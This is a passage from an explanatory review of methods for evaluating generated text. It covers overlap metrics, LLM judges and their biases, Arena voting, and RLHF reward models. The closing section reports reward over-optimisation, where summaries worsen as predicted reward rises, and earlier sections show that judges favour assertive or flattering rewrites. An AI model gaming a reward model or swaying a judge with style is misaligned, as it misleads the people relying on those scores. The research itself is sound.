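Translation metrics have a similar weakness. WMT25 included sets of translations that research teams had designed to expose faults in metrics. Lavie and colleagues report that current metrics, including the newer ones, can still give good scores to fluent text that has little to do with the source.

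An overall preference can also hide the reason for a choice. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model revise summaries after criticism from an LLM judge, and asked people to compare each revision with the original. The revised summaries won 89% of the overall votes and 97% of the votes on coverage, but 62% on accuracy and only 46% on clarity. The evaluators could declare a tie, so the revision was not necessarily less accurate in the other 38% of cases. People's overall choice seems to have mostly followed coverage. Reporting only the 89% could wrongly suggest that the revisions improved accuracy to the same extent.

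### How far human ratings can settle the question

A metric's correlation with human ratings depends partly on how well the raters agree with each other. In *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators each rated 651 translations between Chinese and English on a scale of 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten ratings for the same translation averaged 15.6 points. A metric can't correlate closely with one annotator's ratings if another annotator would give quite different ones. Averaging several annotators' ratings reduces this problem.

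The Tencent researchers also asked translation experts to revise the ten annotators' scores, and used the averages of the revised scores as the standard. On average, the annotators put two translations of the same text in the same order as the standard only 54.7% of the time. Tencent's own LLM judge did so 59.9% of the time, a higher rate than seven of the ten annotators. The comparison may have favoured the annotators, because the standard was built from their scores. If the standard is right, the judge still misordered about two pairs in five, though some of these pairs may have been so close in quality that neither order was clearly correct.

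Close competitors are hard to rank at system level too. A metric can correlate highly with human ratings by separating good systems from bad ones, but that is little help to a developer choosing between two good ones. In *JP-TL-Bench*, which tests translation between Japanese and English, the six strongest models all had COMET scores between 0.87 and 0.89, although their win rates with an LLM judge ranged from 73% to 96%. The wider range would make differences easier to detect, but it doesn't show that the judge ranked the models correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the judge and one of the six models, and it also produced the translations that COMET used as references.

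Raters may also want something different from what the text's eventual readers want. Cachola and colleagues asked 20 volunteers, including nurses, students and researchers, to submit questions from their own work. The volunteers then chose between summaries of relevant papers in 420 comparisons. Cachola and colleagues measured how well the metrics' scores agreed with these choices using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was between −0.03 and 0.17 for ROUGE and the other traditional metrics, and between −0.18 and 0.16 for the LLM judges. Telling the judges about the reader's job and needs did not improve agreement.

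This was not a fair test of ROUGE, because the only reference was a list of the papers' titles. That does not explain the judges' poor results. However, all four summaries of each set of papers came from two capable models, so the task was harder than telling good summaries from bad ones. A nurse and a researcher may reasonably prefer different summaries of the same papers, so a high correlation with average ratings would not show that a metric can choose the right summary for either of them.

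### Overlap scores as a check during development

BLEU came to be used more broadly than Papineni and colleagues proposed. They wanted to give developers, who change a translation system every day, a quick way to "weed out bad ideas from good ideas". Later evidence gives this use some support. Reiter found mostly adequate correlations with human ratings for translation systems, and chrF was close to the best LLM judges at ranking systems in 2026. An overlap score takes very little compute, and the same program gives the same result every time. A sudden fall in the score can reveal that a system has started to leave out sentences or write in the wrong language.

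The cost argument is weaker than it was in 2002. JP-TL-Bench uses an LLM judge to make 1,400 comparisons for each model, which costs about $7 and usually takes 10 to 30 minutes. That is affordable for a final choice between a few models, but less so for testing hundreds of versions in dozens of languages.

Most of these studies also differ from everyday development. WMT compares systems from many teams, while a developer usually compares two versions of the same system. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested that BLEU is more reliable when the systems use similar technology, which should help here. But the two versions may differ very little in quality, and correlations across a wide range of systems are weak evidence about such small differences. A ten-point fall in BLEU after a software change is a good reason to look for a fault, but a half-point gain is not enough to show that the translations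 have improved.

JP-TL-Bench recommends using COMET and similar metrics to check a large set of texts for obvious problems, then using pairwise judgements to compare the systems that pass. This is sensible for translation if the developer also compares the judge's choices with human choices on some of the same close comparisons. For summaries, requiring a high overlap score is a poor filter because it may exclude the ones readers would prefer.

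## Open-ended instructions: agreement with human votes

Many requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. For example, a Reddit user asked, "You're in charge of renaming Earth. What's the new name?" If the reference is "Terra" and a model suggests "Blue", then "Blue" scores zero on every overlap metric, although neither name is better.

Answers that differ from a reference are often still correct. Palani and Setlur (2026), in *LEXARA-RF*, studied 120 answers in which a model drew a chart and explained it. They scored each answer against a reference and, separately, against the data and the request. The two scores differed clearly on 36 answers, and two annotators looked for the reason. They judged that 44% of these answers were valid alternatives, 32% differed only in wording, and 24% had real errors.

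Across all 120 answers, the median correlation with experts' ratings was 0.60 for the checks without a reference, compared with 0.24 for ROUGE-L and 0.18 for BLEU. Versions of the same checks that used a reference agreed with the experts about as well, so the low correlations for ROUGE-L and BLEU came mostly from matching words rather than from using a reference.

### Scoring answers against many references

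More references should help, and Reddit threads supply many. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, collected 15,000 questions posted to r/AskReddit in September 2025, after the training cutoffs of all five models tested. The references were people's direct replies, with a median of 14 per question. The five models, all openly available and small (7 to 10 billion parameters), had to answer each question in under 50 words. The researchers dropped every question that any model declined to answer, for example by pointing out that it was an AI, leaving 11,528.

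To see how an unrelated answer would score, they also compared each question's replies with a model's answer to a different question. The table gives average scores on a scale of 0 to 100. BLEU-1 is BLEU computed on single words only, and cosine similarity compares two vectors, each representing a whole text.

| | Randomly paired answers | Real answers, five models |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 16.6 | 21.1 to 22.6 |
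| ROUGE-L F1 | 12.3 | 16.7 to 21.8 |
| BERTScore F1 | 84.3 | 85.3 to 86.6 |
| Cosine similarity | 4.7 | 28.6 to 29.2 |

All five models beat the random pairing on all four scores, so the scores are sensitive to what an answer is about. However, an answer to the wrong question still gets a BERTScore of 84, so a BERTScore of 86 does not mean near-perfect agreement.

Krishnappa and colleagues call this gap "validity", using the word in a much narrower sense than usual. A score is valid in this sense if it is higher for related text than for unrelated text. They point out that a score can pass this test without tracking quality. A false or useless answer on the right topic would still score higher than a random one.

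Discriminative power is how well a score distinguishes one model from another. The paper measures it with Cohen's d, which is the average difference between two models' scores on the same question divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.1 means that the model with the higher average scores higher on about 54% of questions. The largest d between any two models was below 0.14 for BLEU-1 and below 0.1 for cosine similarity, the score with the widest gap between real and random answers.

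Other scores seemed to do better, with a largest d of 0.40 for ROUGE-L and 0.63 for BERTScore precision. But BERTScore precision ranked the models almost exactly by average answer length, from the shortest (12 words) to the longest (33). When the researchers removed the effect of length, its largest d fell to 0.09. The two models with the shortest answers also had the highest ROUGE-L scores.

The five models may be about equally good, so these results don't prove that the scores miss real differences in quality. Three LLM judges gave real answers an average of 4.1 to 4.6 out of 5 for relevance and mismatched answers 1.2, but they also had trouble telling the models apart. On how well an answer reflected the Reddit replies, the largest difference between models was d = 0.16. The gaps in relevance were wider, but they favoured longer answers. Nobody collected human ratings, which might show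 whether the models differ in quality.

A ranking can be repeatable even when d is small. With 11,528 questions, a d of 0.1 is more than ten times its standard error, so repeating the test on similar questions would almost certainly put those two models in the same order. But there is no evidence that the higher-ranked model writes better answers.

### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

Human votes need no reference and offer a more direct check. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, who built MT-Bench, reported that GPT-4 agreed with people's choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Researchers such as Krishnappa and colleagues still cite that work as grounds for trusting LLM judges.

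The 80% agreement figure leaves out ties. If each answer is equally likely to win, chance gives 50% agreement, so 80% corresponds to a kappa of 0.6. The test was also fairly easy. It used questions written to tell models apart, expert annotators, and only six models, which ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker ones. A judge and a person agree more often when one answer is plainly better.

### Five judges and 4,000 Arena battles

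Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, ran a harder test with newer judges. They preregistered their hypotheses, prompt and analysis before collecting the verdicts. They took 4,000 battles among nine models from Arena, where visitors had voted on them between April and July 2025. All were single-turn conversations in which the voter had picked a winner. Five LLM judges read each battle twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. If a judge picked different answers in the two orders, or called a tie in either, the result counted as a tie.

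Han and Kim predicted that judges would often disagree with individual votes (a median kappa below 0.6) but still rank the models much as the votes did (a median tau above 0.8). The median kappa was 0.22 and the median tau was 0.67, so only the prediction about individual votes held.

| Judge | Kappa with the votes | Tau with the human ranking | Pairs of models in the opposite order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
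| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

A kappa of 0.22 is low. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the median judge, called a tie in 13% of battles. Assuming that voters chose the left and right answers equally often, it matched the voter about 64% of the time when it picked a winner, compared with about 70% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 54% for GPT-6 Luna. The drop from MT-Bench's 80% doesn't mean judges have become worse, because the prompts, voters and models were all different.

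Averaging over many battles doesn't remove a consistent preference, and GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, strongly favoured Anthropic's models. In battles between an Anthropic model and another company's model, Luna scored the Anthropic model 0.245 higher on average than the voters did, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The voters had put the three Anthropic models in the last three places, so this preference probably explains much of why Luna's ranking differed from theirs. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, and Han and Kim can't tell whether that setting caused the preference.

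Larger judge models did not agree more with the voters. Haiku, a cheap older model, came closer to the human ranking than Opus or Sonnet. Han and Kim suggest, without testing it, that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do. All five judges also rated models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did.

The study covers only nine models, so a few reversed pairs change tau a good deal. Han and Kim also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing the three Anthropic judges' results, for what they describe as logistical reasons. Even so, the range from 0.17 to 0.89 is wide enough that a developer who uses one judge without checking it against human votes can't know whether its ranking resembles the human one.

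### Why agreement between judges did not settle the matter

A developer without human votes might repeat the test with a judge from another company and trust the result if the two judges agree. Han and Kim tried this with the three low-cost judges, Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna. In 23 pairs of models, one model won the human vote by a statistically significant margin. The table shows how many of these pairs also had a significant result from the judges, and how often that result had the same winner as the votes.

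| Source of the result | Pairs with a result | Same winner as the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

Requiring the models to agree raised the average share of results that matched the votes from 80% to 90%. The whole gain came from discarding Luna's mistakes, but any combination with Luna left 15 of the 23 pairs without a result. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite did not raise the share, because both were wrong about the same pair.

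Without human votes, a developer could not tell these cases apart. Whether Haiku agrees with Flash-Lite or with Luna, the developer sees only two judges choosing the same winner, and the verdicts don't show which judges follow human preferences.

More verdicts would not solve this problem. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 battles to see how many each judge needed to match the voters' overall choice at least 95% of the time. With 25 verdicts, Haiku and Flash-Lite reached that rate for 22 of 23 pairs. Luna fell short on 16 of the pairs at every sample size. Han and Kim recommend checking judges against a small set of human-labelled comparisons from the task at hand, which would probably have revealed Luna's poor agreement with voters quickly.

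The judges also tended to disagree with the voter in the same battles. All three low-cost judges picked a winner in 2,351 battles, and in 15.8% of these all three disagreed with the voter. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%.

This looks like a shared bias, but it could also come from odd votes, since each battle had only one vote. Suppose the three judges always chose the answer most readers would prefer, and one voter in six chose the other answer because of unusual taste or a careless click. All three judges would then disagree with the vote in about 17% of battles without any bias. Several votes on each battle would help separate these explanations. Odd votes matter less in averages over many battles, where the three judges shared only one wrong result.

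Arena's own analysis, *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (September 2026), found that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Han and Kim report that twelve models judging 1,460 English battles from 2026 agreed with each other far more often than with the voter. When all twelve chose the same answer, the voter had chosen it only 60.6% of the time.

Self-preference alone is unlikely to explain that figure, since at most two of the twelve judges could have written the answers in any one battle. The judges may share some other preference, such as for a particular style. But this analysis compares the judges with a single voter per battle, so it can't show how often all twelve were wrong.

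### What voters may not notice

Voters have trouble spotting invented statutes and other false claims. In July 2026 Arena introduced an optional ranking that accounts for factual accuracy. It extracted over 2 million claims from answers in about 170,000 battles and used AI search agents to estimate the probability that each claim was true. In ordinary text battles, 87% of the claims were true. Answers contained five claims on average, so there were roughly two false claims for every three answers. Accuracy was lowest on legal and government tasks.

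In each battle, Arena averages the probabilities for each answer's claims, and the answer with the higher average wins on factuality. A larger gap counts as a stronger win. An answer with no checkable claims ties with an accurate answer and beats an inaccurate one. A Bradley–Terry model then finds the strengths that best fit the votes and the factuality results together, with a default weight of 25% for factuality.

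The weight is a compromise, because a model could avoid every error by making no claims, which would make it useless. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes the fact-checking as "very pedantic" and warns that it may not match what people find useful. Averaging also doesn't account for how much an error matters. A letter with 19 true claims and one invented statute averages 95%, which is higher than the 90% for a letter with nine true claims and a trivial mistake in a date.

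Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference and factuality scores. As factuality is given more weight, scores tend to rise or stay the same for OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models, and to fall or stay the same for Anthropic's and Google's models.

Arena's announcement doesn't give the share of battles in which voters chose the less accurate answer, and readers can't infer it from these findings, including the weak correlation. If most models made errors about equally often, the correlation would be weak whether voters rejected every false claim they saw or never noticed errors at all. Arena could calculate the share directly, because it has both a vote and an accuracy estimate for many of these battles.

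Votes do reflect content to some degree. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) reports that in about 7,000 battles between search answers, votes correlated significantly with automatic scores for how many key facts each answer covered. But these scores don't measure accuracy. As Arena points out, a long answer full of facts may look comprehensive and win the vote while containing more errors.

### How much a single vote can matter

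Even as a record of preferences, a ranking can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the top model. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two (0.003%) made the top two models, both versions of GPT-4 Turbo, swap places. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

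Their program estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and recalculates the ranking to confirm the change. Upsets have the most influence because, in the Bradley–Terry calculation, a vote's effect on a model's strength is the difference between the result and the predicted probability of a win. If a model has a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent, a loss counts 0.95 against it, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal. Both removed votes were upsets, in which one of the two GPT-4 versions lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th.

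Huang and colleagues applied the same test to other rankings:

| Votes or games | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

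The test searches for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader, so the result mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. The basketball result suggests that close rankings of this kind are fragile whatever is being ranked. The ranges of ranks that Arena publishes should help readers notice near-ties, but they don't remove the problem. Huang and colleagues found cases where a model was the sole leader by that method but lost this status after the program removed a small share of the votes.

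They attribute MT-Bench's greater stability to its expert annotators and carefully designed questions. Wider gaps between its six models may also contribute, since larger gaps make rankings harder to change. LLM judges' rankings were not consistently more or less sensitive than people's.

### What the votes establish

Arena's voters write their own prompts, so they are good judges of whether an answer suited them, but a second person rarely votes on the same prompt. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a collection of these votes, almost no prompt appears with more than one pair of models.

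Arena had collected more than 82 million votes by June 2026. More votes narrow the confidence intervals but don't change who votes or what the voters ask about. A high Arena score is good evidence that these users liked a model's answers to their own prompts. Those prompts may have little to do with housing law, so a housing charity that wants a model to draft letters to landlords would need tenants to compare letters about their own cases and a lawyer to check the statutes.

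## Controlled tests: changing one feature of an answer or a comparison

A correlation with human ratings doesn't show which features of an answer affect a score. A judge that prefers long answers will agree with people whenever the better answer is longer. To test for this, a researcher can change one feature of an answer, leave the rest alone and score it again. If changing a feature unrelated to quality moves the score, the score partly depends on that feature. The opposite test changes the meaning but keeps nearly all the words. If the score hardly moves, it is a poor measure of meaning.

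Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, tested 25 automatic metrics this way, with 34 kinds of edit. Some edits damage one particular quality. "Cameron is the director of Titanic" becomes "Kate is the director of Titanic", which is just as fluent but false. Others should make no difference, such as replacing "delicious" with "tasty". Fifteen annotators rated how much each kind of edit altered a sentence, and the researchers put these penalties and the metrics' scores on a scale of 0 to 1:

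deviation = change in human score − change in metric score

The deviation is the metric's deduction minus the annotators' deduction. If annotators take off 0.8 for the wrong director and a metric takes off 0.1, the deviation is −0.7, and the metric is far too lenient. If annotators take off nothing for "tasty" and the metric takes off 0.3, the deviation is 0.3, and the metric is too harsh. For several kinds of edit, the metrics disagreed with the annotators.

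### Changing the meaning or only the words

How much an overlap score drops depends on how many words change and where they are, not on how much the changes matter. If a 50-word medical report matches its reference except that it says "left" instead of "right", its BLEU score is 0.95. If the only differences are instead five harmless synonyms, spread well apart, the score is 0.73.

In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in real reports on spinal MRI scans. They edited each report by fixed rules and scored the result against the original on a scale where an identical report scores 100 and random words score 0. Replacing words with synonyms, such as "small" with "minor", lowered BLEU by 14.2% and BERTScore by 6.6%. Superficial structural changes, such as stock phrases or repetition, lowered BLEU by 12.6% and BERTScore by 11.5%.

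Reversing negations, so that "no evidence of" became "evidence of", lowered the score by 6.6%, and moving findings to the wrong part of the spine lowered it by 5.3%. The paper doesn't name the metric for these two figures, but its chart of the edits shows BERTScore. If that is the metric, reversing a diagnosis lowered BERTScore no more than swapping in synonyms did.

The comparison is rough because the rules changed different numbers of words and because a report with no negations would have kept its full score. One of the supposedly harmless stock phrases, "No additional significant abnormalities are identified", is also a medical claim. Still, a metric that measured clinical accuracy would have penalised a reversed diagnosis much more than a synonym.

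Metrics trained on human judgements can have the same weakness. *REBEAL* (2026) tested xCOMET, a newer metric in the COMET family, by editing the references instead of the translations. It measured the gap between xCOMET's scores and those of a version that uses no reference, which the edits can't affect. Swapping names and other entities changed the average gap by between −0.05 and 0.12 across three language pairs, even when many were wrong. Copying source text into the reference had a larger effect. For English to Korean, the gap was 0.24 with a little copied text and 0.48 with a lot.

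Some of this insensitivity is desirable, because a correct translation shouldn't score lower when its reference contains the wrong name. But a metric that doesn't penalize mismatched names will probably also fail to penalize a translation that gets the name wrong.

### Order

Swapping the order of two answers is the cleanest test of a judge, because neither answer changes. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models judge pairs of answers to 100 AlpacaEval instructions in both orders. They used only pairs of nearly equal quality, meaning that the two answers' average scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10.

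For pairs written by other models, the paper reports how often each judge picked one designated answer in both orders. Either answer could be the designated one, so doubling this figure gives a rough estimate of how often the judge picked the same answer both times. By that estimate, swapping the order changed the choice in about 16% of pairs for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 32% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 46% for Llama 3.3 70B and 84% for Llama 3.1 8B. A judge choosing at random would change its choice in 50% of pairs. If Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts were all readable, it must usually have picked the answer in the same position.

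The order of the answers matters most when they differ little, as with the near-identical summaries in Fang and colleagues' study. People have this bias too. In one kind of Arena battle, voters favoured the answer on the left. Showing each pair in both orders stops the bias from favouring either system.

### Length

Length is harder to change on its own, because every added sentence contains either information or padding. In Dubois and colleagues' test, asking GPT-4 Turbo for detail instead of brevity nearly tripled its win rate, but some of the detail may have been useful. Cachola and colleagues came closer to testing length alone by adding irrelevant sentences to summaries, which tended to raise Llama 3.3 70B's ratings for informativeness.

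Arena's voters also tend to prefer longer answers, but their votes can't show how much of the preference was for useful content.

### Confident, ornate and flattering style

For *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues used answers from MT-Bench. Four openly available models first chose between two answers. Another model, o3-mini, then rewrote the losing answer in a different style, with instructions to keep the facts and even the errors. If the judge now chose the rewritten answer, the researchers counted a flip. (This differs from the flip rate for repeat runs, where nothing in the comparison changes.)

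Assertive rewrites flipped 35.5% of the judges' choices on average, ornate ones 35.2% and flattering ones 34.9%. For assertive rewrites, the rate ranged from 25.5% with Qwen2.5-72B to 42.5% with Llama 3.3 70B, so the larger judges were not consistently less affected.

The three styles were very different but had almost the same effect, so something other than style may explain part of it. Many of the original answers came from much weaker models, such as Alpaca-13B, and o3-mini may have made them clearer regardless of the style requested. Testing a neutral rewrite by o3-mini would show how much of the 35% comes from style.

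The researchers also ran a test in which quality was easier to check, using 400 instructions with formatting rules that a program can verify, such as "reply in exactly 3 paragraphs". They told the judges to consider only those rules. Both answers followed all the rules, but the judges still tended to favour assertive, ornate or flattering versions. Tripathi and colleagues point to earlier research that found similar biases in people.

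### A judge's own answers

If a judge model scores its own answers higher than other models' answers, it may be biased or its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgements of their quality, instead of with its scores for other models' answers.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used maths problems, multiple-choice questions and short programming tasks, all with known answers, in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* Eleven judge models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. In the main test, the judges gave a verdict without writing out any reasoning.

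When exactly one of the two answers to a maths problem was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, its choice was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on maths problems and 73% of the time on multiple-choice questions.

Both findings can be true because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose that exactly one of two answers is right on each of 100 problems, and that the judge wrote the right one on 96 of them. If the judge always chose its own answer, it would be right 96% of the time but would miss all four of its mistakes. The 86% is therefore much stronger evidence of a problem than the 96.6% is of fairness.

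However, the 86% doesn't prove that the model favours its own writing. A model that has made a mistake may repeat it when checking the answer, and might accept the same wrong answer from any other model. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and less often still when that reasoning was long.

Yang and colleagues tested for self-preference on their pairs of nearly equal answers. For each judge, they took the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer in both orders and subtracted the corresponding share for a designated answer by another model. The results ranged from −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (19% minus 42%) to 0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat (74% minus 43%). Eight of the 20 judges significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them, so self-preference is not a general rule.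 However, Arena found self-preference overall when it compared LLM judges with human voters, who had written neither answer.

This method doesn't fully separate authorship from style either. A judge that favours bullet points and uses them in its own answers will tend to choose those answers even if it doesn't identify them as its own. Human experts agreed with the automatic sorting on about 80% of difficult pairs, so the pairs were also only roughly equal in quality. The cause of the bias hardly matters for a leaderboard, because the bias moves the judge's own model up or down either way. Asking the more biased judges to compare five qualities separately, such as accuracy and clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

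### Comparing two answers or rating each one alone

Some of these biases may come from the comparison itself. Tripathi and colleagues repeated their style test with absolute scores, where the judge rates each answer alone from 1 to 7. About 9% of preferences flipped, compared with 35% in pairwise judgements. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) also found in *The Comparative Trap* that pairwise comparison strengthens judges' preference for wordy and authoritative answers. When two answers are about equally good, style may be the most obvious difference between them.

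Ratings are coarse, which may explain part of the gap. When both answers followed all the formatting rules, ratings tied on 85% to 93% of pairs, while pairwise judgements tied on only 2% to 7%. Ties were the correct result here, but a judge that gave every answer a 5 would also produce a tie every time, and its preferences would never flip.

Another test makes this explanation less likely. One answer followed all three formatting rules, while the other broke one, two or three of them and sounded more confident. When two larger judges rated each answer alone, they identified the better one about as often as they had without the confident wording. Their accuracy fell sharply when they compared the two answers directly, especially if the confident answer broke only one or two rules.

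Some evidence also favours comparison. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) asked LLM judges which answers to finance, maths and reasoning questions were correct. The judges agreed with experts more when choosing between two answers than when marking one. Without a reference answer, GPT-4o's agreement with experts (kappa) on questions it could answer itself was 0.78 for pairs and 0.46 for single answers.

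Krumdick and colleagues warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because every pair contained one right answer and one wrong one, which makes the pairwise task easier. A judge that rates the right answer 40% likely to be correct and the wrong one 20% will choose correctly between them, but it may mark both wrong if it sees them separately.

Comparison therefore seems safer when one answer is clearly better, and separate ratings seem safer when the answers are close and differ mainly in style. The evidence for separate ratings comes largely from four older models that gave verdicts without reasoning first, so newer judges may behave differently. Judges may also be able to combine the two methods. Jeong and colleagues had judges reason about each answer separately before comparing them. This improved results on LLMBar, a benchmark designed to mislead judges, and did better than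 separate ratings on MT-Bench.

### When the judge can't answer the question

*No Free Labels* also tested the effect of giving a judge a reference. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions and answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each answer as right or wrong. Five of the models then acted as judges. The table shows their agreement with the experts (kappa) on pairs of answers, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

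| Judge | Judge was right: no reference | Judge was right: human reference | Judge was wrong: no reference | Judge was wrong: its own answer as reference | Judge was wrong: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
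| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on questions it had answered incorrectly. This comparison is not controlled, because those questions may also have been harder to judge for other reasons. The effect of the reference is better established, because only the reference changed. A human reference raised agreement for every judge. For all but Yi 1.5 34B, the gain was much larger on questions the judge had answered incorrectly. On those questions, Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference did better than GPT-4o without one.

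The reference helped mainly because it was correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with a human reference and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answer, which experts had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Wrong references are also a risk in practice, since 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

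The gain from human references may be somewhat overstated, because the finance experts also had those references when they marked the answers. If a reference was wrong, the experts and the judge could have made the same mistake.

BLEU and ROUGE also used the human references, but even the weakest judge with a reference agreed with the experts more than any of the older methods did. Without a reference, some judges did no better than word overlap. For questions with a correct answer, the best method combined the two approaches by having an LLM judge compare the answers using a reference that a person had supplied or checked.

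### How much a bias changes a ranking

A controlled test can prove that a bias exists, but the bias's effect on a ranking depends on how often the competing systems differ in that feature. Suppose two equally good models would each win half of their comparisons, but a confident tone turns 35% of a model's losses into wins. If one model always sounds confident and the other never does, the confident one wins 67.5% of comparisons (0.50 + 0.35 × 0.50), a lead of about 127 Elo points. If it sounds confident on a tenth of prompts, it wins about 52% of comparisons, a lead of 12 points. If both models sound equally confident, the bias favours neither.

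Tripathi and colleagues tested an extreme case by making the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench more assertive. These models rose sharply in the pairwise ranking, while the ranking from absolute scores changed less. The test shows that a developer could exploit the bias toward assertive answers, but not that the bias had distorted the original ranking, where every model wrote in its usual style. To estimate that distortion, researchers would have to measure how much the models' unedited answers differ in assertiveness and have experts judge a sample of the same pairs while ignoring tone.

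## Training experiments: what happens when a score becomes the target

A score can match people's judgments of ordinary outputs but stop matching them once someone selects or trains outputs to raise it. Suppose a program rates the politeness of letters to landlords by counting the word "please". For letters that tenants write themselves, the count may be a fair guide. But if a developer generates a thousand letters and keeps the one with the highest count, that letter will probably be absurd. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

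Developers can raise a score in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N outputs and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A score used this way is called a reward, and a reward model is a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer. To test whether a score stays valid when it becomes the target, researchers raise it and ask people whether the outputs have improved.

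### Summaries trained on human preferences

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI ran the classic experiment of this kind. They showed people pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, asked which was better, and collected about 65,000 choices. They then trained a reward model to predict these choices by scoring each summary. The first summary's score minus the second's was the predicted log-odds that people would prefer the first, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

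The researchers then trained a summariser by reinforcement learning to maximise this reward:

reward = r − λ × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here r is the reward model's score, p_new is the probability that the summariser now gives to the summary, and p_old is the probability it gave before this training. The second term penalises summaries that the original model was unlikely to write. A smaller λ lets the summariser move further from its original behaviour to get a high score.

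People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43%. Length explains some of the gain, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter preference-trained model about 65% of the time. The quality of the users' summaries probably mattered too, since a model trained to imitate mediocre summaries learns to write mediocre ones. People gave the users' summaries full marks only 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model's.

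Stiennon and colleagues compared the reward models with ROUGE using best-of-N selection. The 1.3-billion-parameter imitation model generated up to 2,048 summaries of each post, and they kept the one with the highest ROUGE score or the highest reward. As the number of summaries grew, quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower level.

They also measured how often each score agreed with people about two summaries by the same model:

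| Who wrote the summaries (6.7 billion parameters) | Two people agree | Reward model agrees with people | ROUGE agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% |
| Preference-trained model | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% |

Stiennon and colleagues conclude that ROUGE fails to track quality as models improve. However, agreement fell by 7 to 10 points in every column, probably because the preference-trained model's summaries were harder for anyone to tell apart. The drop took ROUGE from only slightly better than chance to no better than chance.

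### The point at which summaries got worse

The researchers also used an earlier version of the reward model to train several summarisers with different penalties, and had people compare the results with the Reddit users' summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse even as the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually, higher rewards went with lower human preference.

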